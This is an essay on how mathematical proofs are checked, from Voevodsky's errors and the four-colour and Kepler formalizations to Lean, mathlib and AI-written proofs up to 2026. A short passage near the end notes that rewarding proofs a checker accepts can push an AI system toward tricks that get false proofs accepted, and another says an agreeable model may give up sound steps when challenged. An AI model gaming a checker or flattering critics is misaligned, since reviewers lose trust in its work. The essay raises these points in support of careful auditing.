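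In October 1998 Carlos Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that this could not be true. The heart of his argument is short. Take the path that stays at one point, and consider ways of sliding it around and back to itself. Two of these, *a* and *b*, can follow one another in time, written *a* · *b*, or sit side by side, written *a* ∘ *b*. Let *e* be the slide that does nothing. In a strict system the two operations obey the rule

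(*a* ∘ *b*) · (*c* ∘ *d*) = (*a* · *c*) ∘ (*b* · *d*).

Inserting *e* in two different ways gives

- *a* · *b* = (*a* ∘ *e*) · (*e* ∘ *b*) = (*a* · *e*) ∘ (*e* · *b*) = *a* ∘ *b*
- *a* · *b* = (*e* ∘ *a*) · (*b* ∘ *e*) = (*e* · *b*) ∘ (*a* · *e*) = *b* ∘ *a*

So the two operations are the same and the order never matters. In an actual space, *a* · *b* and *b* · *a* need not be equal, but one can be deformed into the other, and the deformation carries information. For the surface of a ball, that information is not trivial, and a strict groupoid cannot record it. Specialists already knew of this difficulty. Simpson showed that no reasonable way of turning strict groupoids into spaces, including the one that Kapranov and Voevodsky had used, can overcome it.

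Voevodsky remained sure that he was right until the autumn of 2013, 15 years later. He and Kapranov had considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. He gave two other reasons for the delay. First, Simpson could not say where the mistake in their paper was, so the mistake might have been in his counterexample instead. Second, both authors had strong reputations by then, so other researchers quietly stopped using the result without confronting them. The specialist paper *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* treated Simpson's conclusion as proved in 2012, when Voevodsky still disbelieved it.

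Finding the faulty step took longer. According to *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), its location was still unclear 19 years after Simpson's paper. *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) traced it to the sentence beginning "Therefore there exists a sequence" in the proof of Lemma 3.4, and gave a counterexample to it. Readers had had access to that sentence for about three decades. As with Cauchy's theorem, a proof assistant would have stopped at the faulty step.

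Voevodsky's other error was in a 1992–93 paper that supported his work on motivic cohomology, a theory linking algebraic geometry and topology. Several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 and used it in their own research, but none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky discovered the error only in 1999–2000, while he was giving lectures at the Institute and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications and published the correction in 2006. He explained the oversight by saying that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check, and resembles arguments known to be correct.

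Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* counts two errors in about 60 papers, which is not a bad record. The damage was small, since one result was repairable and people had stopped relying on the other. Voevodsky told Quanta Magazine in 2015 that mathematics was in danger of accumulating mistakes. The way people found the errors justifies his alarm better than their number or the damage they did. Seminars had missed a false lemma for six years, and only line-by-line checking, which few papers receive, exposed it.

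Voevodsky was planning work on more complicated structures, whose proofs would be very hard to read, and asked who would catch his mistakes if errors in simpler arguments took years to correct. Around 2000 he looked for a practical proof assistant and could not find one. He recalled that computer checking was almost a forbidden subject among mathematicians, and that conversations about it drifted to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which had nothing to do with the problem. He concluded that the set-based foundations of mathematics were part of the obstacle, and from 2005 he developed a replacement that he called univalent foundations. Its basic objects are homotopy types, the deformable shapes in his paper with Kapranov, and people can use it inside a proof assistant.

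By 2014 Vladimir Voevodsky did his own mathematics with a proof assistant, and said he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes or how to convince others. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations* reports his estimate that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification. If that is roughly right, authors do most of the checking that makes an informal proof reliable, before any referee sees it.

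### The gap in the finite simple groups

A group is an algebraic description of symmetry, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem sorts the finite simple groups into several infinite families and 26 exceptions. Solomon (2018) reports in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that the original proof was scattered over hundreds of journal articles, some of which cited work that never appeared in print. Jaffe and Quinn give its length as 15,000 pages.

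Most mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups from about 1980. One of its cases concerned the "quasithin" groups, which Geoffrey Mason had announced he had settled. He never published the work. He had slowly sent a long manuscript to a few people, section by section, and it took years for anyone to realise that it was incomplete. *Quasithin Groups* (1998) records that its authors began a new treatment in January 1996. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the finished version in 2004, in two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages. They found no new groups, so the theorem's list of simple groups did not change.

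For 24 years, people relied on a theorem that nobody had fully proved. Aschbacher wrote in 2004, in an extract on MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, that virtually all the major problems open in finite group theory before 1980 had been solved, largely by using the classification. If the missing case had contained another group, some of those solutions might have been false. *The Classification* contains a related worry, that somebody may have wrongly ruled out a group during the programme because they did not really believe it existed.

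Well-placed people knew that part of the proof was missing. Saunders Mac Lane mentioned in 1994 that a small part was still unpublished. In the same collection Hirsch, who was further from the subject, had only heard that some parts had never been finished, and asked, "Who's in charge here, anyway?" Authors had vouched for their own articles and referees for the articles they read, but no one had vouched for the whole proof. A proof assistant would have exposed this gap easily, since it can report whether a theorem depends on an unproved step. Solomon and his colleagues have been rewriting the proof in one place since 1982, and by 2018 they had published seven of a planned twelve volumes. Solomon (2018) recalls in *Afterword to the article "A brief history of the classification"* that he had predicted in print that the quasithin theorem would appear in 2001 or 2002, and that Serge Lang telephoned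 to tell him that one can never assert a theorem will be proved until it is.

### What a peer gives a checker

Human peers checked one another's work imperfectly, but four things helped them. The writer could answer questions, had a reputation at risk, made familiar kinds of mistakes, and could write only a limited amount.

An AI system can also answer questions, but its answers are harder to interpret than a mathematician's. Thurston could ask colleagues what they had meant, and they remembered working the idea out. An AI model may construct an explanation afterwards from the same text the reader has. If it tends to agree with people, it may also give up a sound step as readily as a bad one when challenged. Nelson's concession was more convincing because he had strong reasons to resist. Still, being able to question a human author helped less in practice than in theory, since nobody pressed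 Voevodsky.

An AI system has no career to lose. The company that built it and anyone who signs the paper have reputations, but the company's depends on thousands of outputs, so one bad lemma barely affects it. Reputation made human authors careful, but it also made readers lazy, as both of Voevodsky's errors showed. Readers might check an unknown AI system's work more closely than they checked his. If its record is good, they will start to trust it as they trusted him, and that advantage will fade.

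Familiarity with human error is harder to replace. Thurston's readers could sense a weak point because they had made similar mistakes themselves, but AI output lacks the surface signs that Klowden and Tao's "smell" depends on. Errors in AI output are therefore more likely to be the kind that seminars missed for six years. Some AI proofs, including the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, are so hard to read that readers would struggle to sense a weak point.

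AI removes the limit that human speed puts on mathematical output. Thurston could prove theorems faster than he could write them up, and the classification of finite simple groups took a whole community decades, yet its proofs still appeared faster than people could check them. A kernel could check what Claude wrote for the Fermat project, but if a system produced informal proofs at even a small fraction of Claude's speed, referees would face them in the large numbers that Jaffe and Quinn feared.

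## 1976 to 2022: proofs that referees could not check by hand

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England. Appel and Haken analysed some 10,000 cases by hand and left about a billion to a computer. Richard Lipton writes in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that this reliance on a computer puts the proof beyond human checking. Lipton, who worked at Yale at the time, recalls that the mathematics department there quickly invited Haken to speak and that people filled the room.

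Proofs like this one are a closer precedent for AI output than the rigorization of analysis is. Euler and Cauchy had themselves worked out every step that their readers doubted, and the readers lacked exact definitions. Appel and Haken had never seen most of the steps in their proof, because a machine had produced them and there were too many to read. A check by another machine eventually settled the doubts. The comparison still needs testing, because Appel and Haken's program did a narrower job than an AI model does now.

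### The four-colour theorem

The proof starts with the smallest map that would need a fifth colour, if one existed. Mathematicians can assume that exactly three borders meet at every corner. If the map has *F* regions (counting the outside as one), *E* borders and *N* corners, Euler's formula gives *N* − *E* + *F* = 2. Each border has two ends and three ends meet at each corner, so 3*N* = 2*E*. Together, the two equations give *E* = 3*F* − 6. Each border has a region on either side, so the average region has 2*E*/*F* = 6 − 12/*F* sides. That is less than 6, so some region has five sides or fewer.

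If that region has three sides, removing one of its borders gives a smaller map, so four colours are enough. The region's three neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves a colour for the region when the border is restored. In 1879 Alfred Kempe argued that swapping two colours throughout part of the surrounding map can also free a colour for a region with four or five sides. Mathematicians took ten years to notice that, around a five-sided region, one swap can spoil another.

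The modern proof replaces the five-sided region with a list of larger patches. It shows that every map of this kind contains at least one patch on the list, and that a smallest counterexample cannot contain any of them. To rule out a patch, a computer goes through every way to colour the ring of regions around it and checks that colour swaps always make it possible to extend the colouring across the patch. A simplified proof published in the 1990s by Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Thomas has 633 patches. Of these, 137 have a ring of 14 regions, and each requires about 20 million cases.

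In *Formal Proof* (2008), the computer scientist Georges Gonthier wrote that both proofs of the four color theorem combined a text that readers could reasonably check with code that they could not. Running the code again did little to help, since a second run repeats any mistake the programmer made. In 2000 Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq) to prove that part of the newer proof's code was correct. He decided that he could only confirm his specification was right by formalizing the entire theorem, which he finished doing in 2005, 29 years after Appel and Haken's proof.

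Gonthier wrote the case-checking procedure in Coq's own language and proved once that whenever it returns "true", the patch cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. Coq could then run the procedure on each patch and accept the result as a proof, without writing out 20 million cases each time. Readers had worried most about the case checking, but this part took a few months of part-time work. The graph theory, which people had been able to follow on paper, took a few years because the published arguments relied on pictures and on facts that specialists took for granted.

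The last part of the work was to make the theorem's statement easier to check, because a reader of a formal proof can skip the argument but still has to understand the definitions. Gonthier had proved a version about abstract networks before he realised that a sceptic would have to untangle some 5,000 lines of technical material to see that it was about maps. He then proved the theorem again for regions of the ordinary plane, so that a reader has to trust only about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

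### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid stacking grocers use for oranges, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), it consisted of a long text and three major pieces of computer code.

The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture checked many individual claims and found them essentially correct every time. Jeffrey Lagarias reported that they were strongly convinced the approach was sound, though it was hard for people to check every step reliably. The slides of a Lean course, *P01 Introduction*, say that after four years the referees called themselves "99% certain" but could not certify the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published a shorter version in 2005,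 and the full proof appeared in 2006. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) acknowledges that the proof was published without complete certification from the referees.

In January 2003, before his proof of the Kepler conjecture was in print, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize it. The proof assumes that a denser packing exists and reduces it to a finite cluster of balls around a central one. A computer then lists every pattern of contacts such a cluster could have, and further calculations rule the patterns out one by one. Flyspeck had to verify the written argument, the list of patterns (18,762 in the final version), nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities (involving functions such as arctangent), and 43,078 systems of linear inequalities.

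A computer cannot test a curved function at infinitely many values, so Flyspeck computed guaranteed bounds instead. For example, the obvious method for showing that *x* − arctan *x* is positive whenever *x* lies between 1 and 2 gives bounds of −0.11 and 1.22, which is inconclusive because the range includes zero. A refined method that also bounds the rate of change gives 0.108 and 0.927, which proves that the expression is positive. Flyspeck's own inequalities had up to six variables, and the project split them into more than 23,000 pieces. Checking them took about 5,000 processor-hours in the summer of 2014, and a second run in the Netherlands that October gave identical results.

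The linear systems show how a checker can use software it does not trust. Take a small example from Hales and colleagues, in which a possible counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

- *x* − 1.42*y* ≤ 3.15
- *x* + *y* ≤ 6
- −*x* ≤ −5

Multiplying the conditions by 1, 1.42 and 2.42 and adding them cancels both unknowns and leaves 0 ≤ −0.43, which is false, so the counterexample cannot exist. Flyspeck used ordinary, unverified programs to search for the multipliers. The proof assistant, HOL Light, only had to multiply and add. If the search program had returned bad multipliers, the sum would not have produced a contradiction, and the check would have failed without proving anything false.

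Flyspeck finished in 2014, 16 years after Hales and Ferguson announced their proof and 11 years after the project began. Its members had corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one, in the hardest estimate of the original text. They also found a bug in the original program that generated the patterns. The bug had not affected the original result, but it had caused an early draft of the rewritten proof to miss two patterns. Hales and colleagues verified the theorem but do not claim to have verified the 1998 proof, because they had reorganised the whole argument to make it easier to formalize.

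The statement needed care here too. In Flyspeck's version, for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, a spherical container of radius *r* holds at most π*r*³/√18 + *cr*² of the balls' centres. Each ball takes up 1/*r*³ of the container's volume, so the density is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, apart from balls that stick out at the edge. As the container grows, *c*/*r* shrinks to zero, leaving Kepler's bound of π/√18.

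The project used two proof assistants, Isabelle and HOL Light, and someone had to copy one statement by hand from the first into the second. Hales and colleagues considered this the step most vulnerable to error. They also cite Mark Adams, a member of the project, who wrote that an auditor of a formal proof should assume malicious intent and look for unapproved axioms, misleading notation and exploited flaws in the software.

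### How Lean checks a proof

The sum of two even numbers is even because 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). In Lean, a definition, a statement and a proof of this fact can look like this:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
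```

The first line defines "even". It says that a natural number *n* is even if there is some *k* with *n* = 2*k*. The next two lines state the theorem. They name two natural numbers *m* and *n*, assume that each is even (`hm` and `hn` are labels for those assumptions), and claim after the colon that *m* + *n* is even. The word `by` opens the proof, and Lean now shows the user a goal, which is to prove `IsEven (m + n)`. The four remaining lines work on that goal:

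- `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` unpacks the assumption that *m* is even. It gives the name *a* to the number that the definition promises and the label `ha` to the fact that *m* = 2*a*.
- `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` does the same for *n*, so that *n* = 2*b*.
- `refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩` offers *a* + *b* as the number that shows *m* + *n* to be even. The question mark marks what still needs proof, and the goal becomes *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*).
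- `rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]` rewrites the goal. It replaces *m* by 2*a* and *n* by 2*b*, then uses the distributive law from Lean's library to expand the right-hand side. Both sides now read 2*a* + 2*b*, and Lean closes the goal.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) describes the same routine for longer proofs. The user writes a line, Lean accepts it or reports an error, and the message "No goals" appears when nothing remains to prove. If the third step of this proof had used *a* + *b* + 1, Lean would have reported an error at the last line, because the two sides would differ by 2.

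Commands such as `obtain` and `rw` are called tactics. The *Introduction* to Heather Macbeth's Lean textbook says that each one carries out a single step of a certain kind of reasoning. Tactics can be elaborate programs with bugs, so Lean does not rely on them being correct. They build a complete proof in a much more basic language, and the kernel checks that proof. The language works on the same principle as Coq's. Every statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type of data in a programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof that *A* implies *B* is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. The kernel confirms that each function in the proof receives an object of the type it expects, and that the finished object has the type stated in the theorem.

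The kernel can be small because it does little. HOL Light's is a few hundred lines long and has ten rules of inference and three axioms, which assert that infinite sets exist, that functions with equal outputs are equal, and that there is a way to choose an element from every nonempty set. Other researchers have formally verified the kernel itself. Lean uses a different logic, but its users can also check which axioms a theorem depends on. The command `#print axioms` lists them and shows whether the author has used the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The classification of finite simple groups had no such check between about 1980 and 2004.

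The kernel cannot check whether the definition is the intended one. If a typing slip put `1 * k` in the first line instead of `2 * k`, every number would be "even" and Lean would still accept every line of the proof. The theorem's name would still refer to even numbers, but the theorem would be almost trivial. Anyone can spot the slip in a definition this short, but when a statement depends on hundreds of definitions, somebody has to go through them, as Gonthier expected of his sceptic.

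### The cost of formalizing by hand

Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed the early proof assistant Automath, noticed that a formal text was longer than the prose it translated by a fairly constant factor, perhaps 10 or 20. The factor did not grow as the translators moved further into a book. Freek Wiedijk later measured it for other systems by compressing both versions, which removes most of the effect of long names and repeated phrases, and dividing the formal version's size by the original's. In Wiedijk's *The "de Bruijn factor"*, the factor for single pages ranges from 0.44, for a number theory text whose formal version is shorter than the original, to 8.8, for a page of topology. It is usually around four, and Wiedijk suspects this is partly because people pick texts their system can handle.

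The ratio of lengths understates the labour. Around 2008 the standard estimate was one week of work for each printed page of textbook mathematics, or about $150 a page at an outsourced wage. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fills 129 pages, counting both Andrew Wiles's paper and the shorter one he wrote with Richard Taylor. At that rate, formalizing it would take one person about two and a half years, even if a research page were as easy as a textbook page. The estimate also assumes that the system's library already contains the results each page relies on. For research mathematics it usually did not, and people had to build the missing theory first, as Gonthier did for graphs.

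The number theorist Kontorovich wrote in September 2025 that he could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them. As far as he could tell, mathematics was growing faster than the formal libraries, so people formalizing it by hand would never catch up. He concluded that formalization needed AI. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a large share of this work, but in 2020 a team that wanted a machine check of a research theorem still had to write nearly all of the formal proof itself.

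### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, of the University of Bonn, asked others to formalize one of his own theorems. He and Dustin Clausen had spent two years developing condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces, the standard setting for continuity, with objects that behave better in algebra. It builds spaces out of dust-like sets, much as decimals build the interval from 0 to 1 out of strings of digits by gluing together pairs such as 0.0999... and 0.1000.... Whether the approach also works for analysis over the real numbers depends on the theorem.

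Scholze explained in *Liquid tensor experiment* why he wanted a machine check of his proof. He had been obsessed with it for much of 2019, and he thought nobody else had dared to look at its details. Study groups were reading about condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before this proof. Others would use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake might stay hidden. He thought 99.9% certainty was not enough for something so fundamental. He also distrusted his own persuasiveness, because his proof of a major conjecture had once convinced top mathematicians and then turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

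Voevodsky had drawn much the same conclusion from his errors. But Scholze asked for the check before anyone had found a problem, when his reputation was strong enough for readers to accept the theorem without it. Quanta (2021) reported that Johan Commelin, who led the formalization, feared he might spend two years on it and then hear that everybody already knew the result because Scholze had proved it. He therefore asked Scholze to say publicly that the check mattered, and Scholze's challenge appeared on Kevin Buzzard's blog on 5 December. Jaffe and Quinn had worried about the same lack of credit for people who verify claims, although their proposals dealt with claims nobody had yet proved.

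The team reached its first target, a technical statement that Scholze considered the heart of the argument, around the beginning of June 2021. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced that the team had finished formalizing the full theorem on 14 July 2022. It credits Commelin, Adam Topaz and 16 others with the formalization, and Scholze with continuous mathematical help. The final statement takes a few lines of Lean because the definitions behind it are elsewhere in the project or in mathlib.

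The proof needed only minor corrections. Scholze wrote in a June 2021 progress post that he had also learned why it worked, which he had not really understood when he issued the challenge. The team had to formalize a fair amount of convex geometry to prove one well-known lemma. Watching this, he realised that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. He had also struggled to keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once, and Lean helped by displaying what remained to prove at each point.

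Similarly, having to make every step explicit led Gonthier to a definition of planarity that he believes is new, and in one place to a formal proof simpler than the informal one. Weierstrass's standard also changed how mathematicians thought, not just which proofs they accepted, so formalization by hand seems to have kept some of that benefit. The people who gained this understanding did the slow work of formalizing themselves. When AI does the formalizing, as it now often does, someone has to study the result afterwards to learn anything from it.

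### mathlib and its reviewers

The Liquid Tensor Experiment relied heavily on mathlib, which began in 2017, when Lean's developers split much of the standard library off from the program. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports that mathlib grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines in its first two years, with 73 contributors and 11 maintainers. By August 2025 it had 1.9 million lines, according to *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025). Older collections were larger. The Mizar system's library had 3.7 million lines, and the Archive of Formal Proofs, written in Isabelle, had 4.8 million, though about half of its articles concern algorithms.

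Consistency matters more to mathlib's users than size. If two people define a group in different ways, theorems about one version do not apply directly to the other, so mathlib tries to use a single, very general definition. Human reviewers must approve every contribution, even though Lean has already checked its proofs. Baanen and colleagues describe this review as a way to keep the library coherent and to teach newcomers how to write good formal mathematics. Mathlib therefore still depends on informal norms of the kind that spread Weierstrass's definitions.

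Programs called linters handle the routine part of reviewing. They flag badly formatted lines, assumptions that a proof never uses and commands that are likely to break when the library changes. Some also warn about code that may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A prototype linter warns about such subtractions unless the author has supplied an assumption that makes them safe. Another flags unclosed sections of code, which can change the meaning of the statements that follow.

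Baanen and colleagues list maintainer overload among the problems they are trying to solve, and they wrote before AI systems could produce millions of lines in days. A kernel can check a new proof in seconds or hours, but an experienced person has to decide whether a definition is the right one for others to build on.

### How close the precedent is

Flyspeck's method for its linear systems is the best match for verifying AI output. An unreliable program proposed an answer and a reliable one checked it, so it did not matter how the first program had found it. A Lean proof written by an AI model works the same way.

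The four-colour programs are a weaker match. Gonthier could prove his case-checker correct because its job had an exact description, and one proof covered all 633 patches. Nobody can write such a description for a language model that produces mathematical prose, so each output needs its own check. A model's errors also differ from a programmer's. Kontorovich explains that these systems choose each next piece of text partly at random, so a mistake can occur at any step. If each step were right 99% of the time and the steps were independent, an argument of 1,000 steps would be entirely correct about 0.004% of the time. This is not an estimate of how often current systems fail, because the calculation ignores a model's ability to go back and correct itself, and Kontorovich grants that better models may manage much longer chains.

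Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one. He would gladly use a system that wrote ten papers a year with formal proofs whose statements he could read for himself. Kontorovich has an interest in this conclusion because he sits on the advisory board of the organisation that develops Lean, but the earlier experience of Hales's referees also supports it. They read carefully for four years and still could not fully certify the proof.

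He also considers the objection that human papers contain errors too. His answer is close to Klowden and Tao's point that smell fails when all 100 papers come from a single AI source. He quotes Buzzard, who has less motivation to read a paper by something that believed only that its claims were "plausible". Appel and Haken wrote their text themselves and said where the computer took over, so readers knew which part needed a different kind of checking. Readers of an AI-written paper don't know this, because any sentence may be unreliable.

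Adams's advice to assume malicious intent has also become more relevant in practice. Hales and colleagues thought HOL Light extremely unlikely to produce a false theorem unless somebody deliberately hacked it, which a team of mathematicians had little reason to do. But training an AI system by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts can favour any trick that gets a false proof accepted, even if nobody intended that. Auditors therefore have to check AI output routinely for such tricks.

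The precedent is least helpful as a guide to pace. Appel and Haken's theorem and Hales's were single results, and mathematicians could live with some doubt about them for 29 and 16 years respectively. Once capable proof assistants existed, most of the remaining delay was the human labour of writing the formal proofs. When an AI system does that labour, the delay can shrink to days, as it did with Claude's 11-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026.

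## 2025 to mid-2026: AI-written informal proofs and the cost of reading them

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within its time limits. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, and former medallists graded them. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned the same score with official certification. Olympiad examiners know the answers in advance, and many people can grade the papers. Neither was true when AI systems started writing proofs for research problems.

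Many of those problems came from the online database of Erdős problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched in 2023. The database lists a problem as "open" when somebody has searched online for a solution and failed to find one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had settled ten such problems by finding solutions already in print. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists them.

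### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In one week of December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports the full counts, including failures. Aletheia's AI verifier read each proof and discarded those it classified as wrong, and people graded the rest.

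| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Candidate solutions that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
| Candidates that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| Of those 13, apparently new | 5 |

The graders therefore read about 15 candidates for each useful result and 40 for each apparently new one. Most were not specialists in the relevant field, and they worked quickly, accepting that some of their judgements would be unreliable. They passed 27 candidates to domain experts, who read about two for each useful result. These figures exclude any correct solutions that the verifier or the graders rejected.

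The slowest part of the experts' work was finding out whether somebody had already published a solution and whether it answered the intended question, rather than checking the proof. As they searched, the number of solutions counted as new fell from nine to five. Erdős problem 397 was dropped because it turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for its olympiad team. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five remaining solutions would make a research paper by itself.

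Problem 654 is an example of what the readers had to check. Erdős asked whether any *n* points, no four of them on a circle, must include one whose distances to the others are nearly all different. Aletheia answered no. It put 2*m* points on the vertical axis at heights ±3ᵏ and 2*m* on the horizontal axis at positions ±2ʲ, using *m* different exponents for each axis, so that *n* = 4*m*.

- A circle crosses each axis at most twice, so four points on one circle would have to be two from each axis. A standard theorem about chords then says that the two heights have the same product as the two horizontal positions. That would make a power of 3 equal to a power of 2, which is impossible.
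- From any point on the vertical axis, the points 2ʲ and −2ʲ on the horizontal axis are equally far away. Those 2*m* points therefore give only *m* distances. The other points on the vertical axis give at most 2*m* − 1 more, so the total is below 3*m*, or three quarters of *n*.

A reader can check this in a few minutes. But the published solution, which people edited from Aletheia's output, also includes most of a page of proof that the two sets of distances never overlap. The bound does not need this, since an overlap would only lower the count. The reader also has to know that Erdős elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out Aletheia's arrangement. Aletheia attempted that version too and got it wrong, so Feng and colleagues counted the problem as partly solved.

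### First Proof

Erdős problems are an imperfect test because nobody can be sure that a model's training text doesn't contain the answers. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They had proved the answers but never published them, and they put encrypted copies online. Anyone could try the questions for a week before the answers were released.

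The organisers did not grade the attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) claimed that at least five of the company's ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. When OpenAI posted them on 14 February, it also believed that its proof for problem 2 was right, but it had withdrawn that claim by 20 February after reading the organisers' commentary and outside analysis. Its staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to expand steps that experts questioned, and picked the best of several attempts. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, the mathematics student Panidapu estimated that AI systems together had solved six to eight of the ten problems. She also quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said that the good solutions were among "an enormous amount of garbage".

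The second batch was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help during the run, on ten new problems. They gave the solutions animal names to hide which system had written them and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions. A solution needed "minor revisions" if a referee was confident that any expert could make the repairs without a further check, and "major revisions" if a flaw would take significant work. Counting the first two grades as passes, as the organisers did, the editors' decisions were as follows:

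| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and others) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Server errors kept ProofCouncil from answering one problem. Technical faults affected Momus, and its cost is an estimate. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system worked mainly by calling ChatGPT 5.5 Pro repeatedly and comparing or criticising its answers. Both cost more than the plain model, but ProofCouncil gained one extra pass and the UCLA system gained none.

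Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. The best was a proof about a randomly disturbed heat equation, which differed from the human solution and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The people who posed the problem had needed four or five weeks to solve it. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

The five ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solutions that passed cost about $23 each in computing. The referees' time was worth far more. They met at Harvard for two days, and if all 30 worked throughout, they spent 60 expert-days on the batch, or about three and a half for each solution that passed. They read only 2.3 solutions for each one that passed, compared with 15 candidates per useful result in the Erdős study. But the First Proof questions had exact statements and known answers, so nobody had to work out what a question meant,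 as readers did in the Erdős study. The difference therefore does not show that AI proofs had become six times as reliable in six months.

The organisers told referees to mark a correct and comprehensible solution no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations were, so a pass did not mean that a journal would have accepted the paper either. This batch was the only evidence Tao chose to discuss on what AI can do in mathematics, and he was also one of the leaders of the UCLA team. OpenAI and Anthropic had donated money to the project, which spent it on creating and assessing the problems, not on its board. The organisers planned a third batch for August to October 2026.

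### The unit-distance disproof

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about a problem Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. With spacing 1/5, each has twelve, because points five spacings apart are now one unit apart, and 5² equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². By adjusting the spacing as the grid grew, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*. He believed that no arrangement could reach *n*¹⁺ᵉ pairs for a fixed *e* > 0 and ever larger *n*, but the model found a way to arrange the points that does.

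Two OpenAI researchers asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used. He was soon convinced. He and eight other mathematicians then wrote a shorter version, which Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, published with their individual comments. It has two main steps:

- Take a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space with *f* coordinates, each of which is a point in the plane. Suppose the lattice contains many vectors whose coordinates all have length 1. Adding one of these to a lattice point moves every coordinate by exactly one unit. Looking at a single coordinate then gives a set of points in the plane with many unit distances. The set has at most *A*ᶠ points and at least ½*B*ᶠ pairs, for some numbers *A* and *B*.
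- Use known results about number fields, which are extensions of the rational numbers, to find such lattices for larger and larger *f* while *A* and *B* stay fixed, with *B* greater than *A*. The number of pairs is then at least ½*n* to the power log *B*/log *A*, which is greater than 1.

In the explicit example, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. Will Sawin simplified the number theory after reading the model's proof. The model had balanced two quantities with some care, which already published results made unnecessary.

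The checking was quick for reasons that would not apply to most AI proofs. Victor Wang noted that the complete argument takes a few pages for someone who has taken a graduate course in number theory, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. People at OpenAI had also used another AI tool, Codex, to improve the exposition. And the result was famous enough to attract nine experts. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that a top journal would probably publish if people alone had written it.

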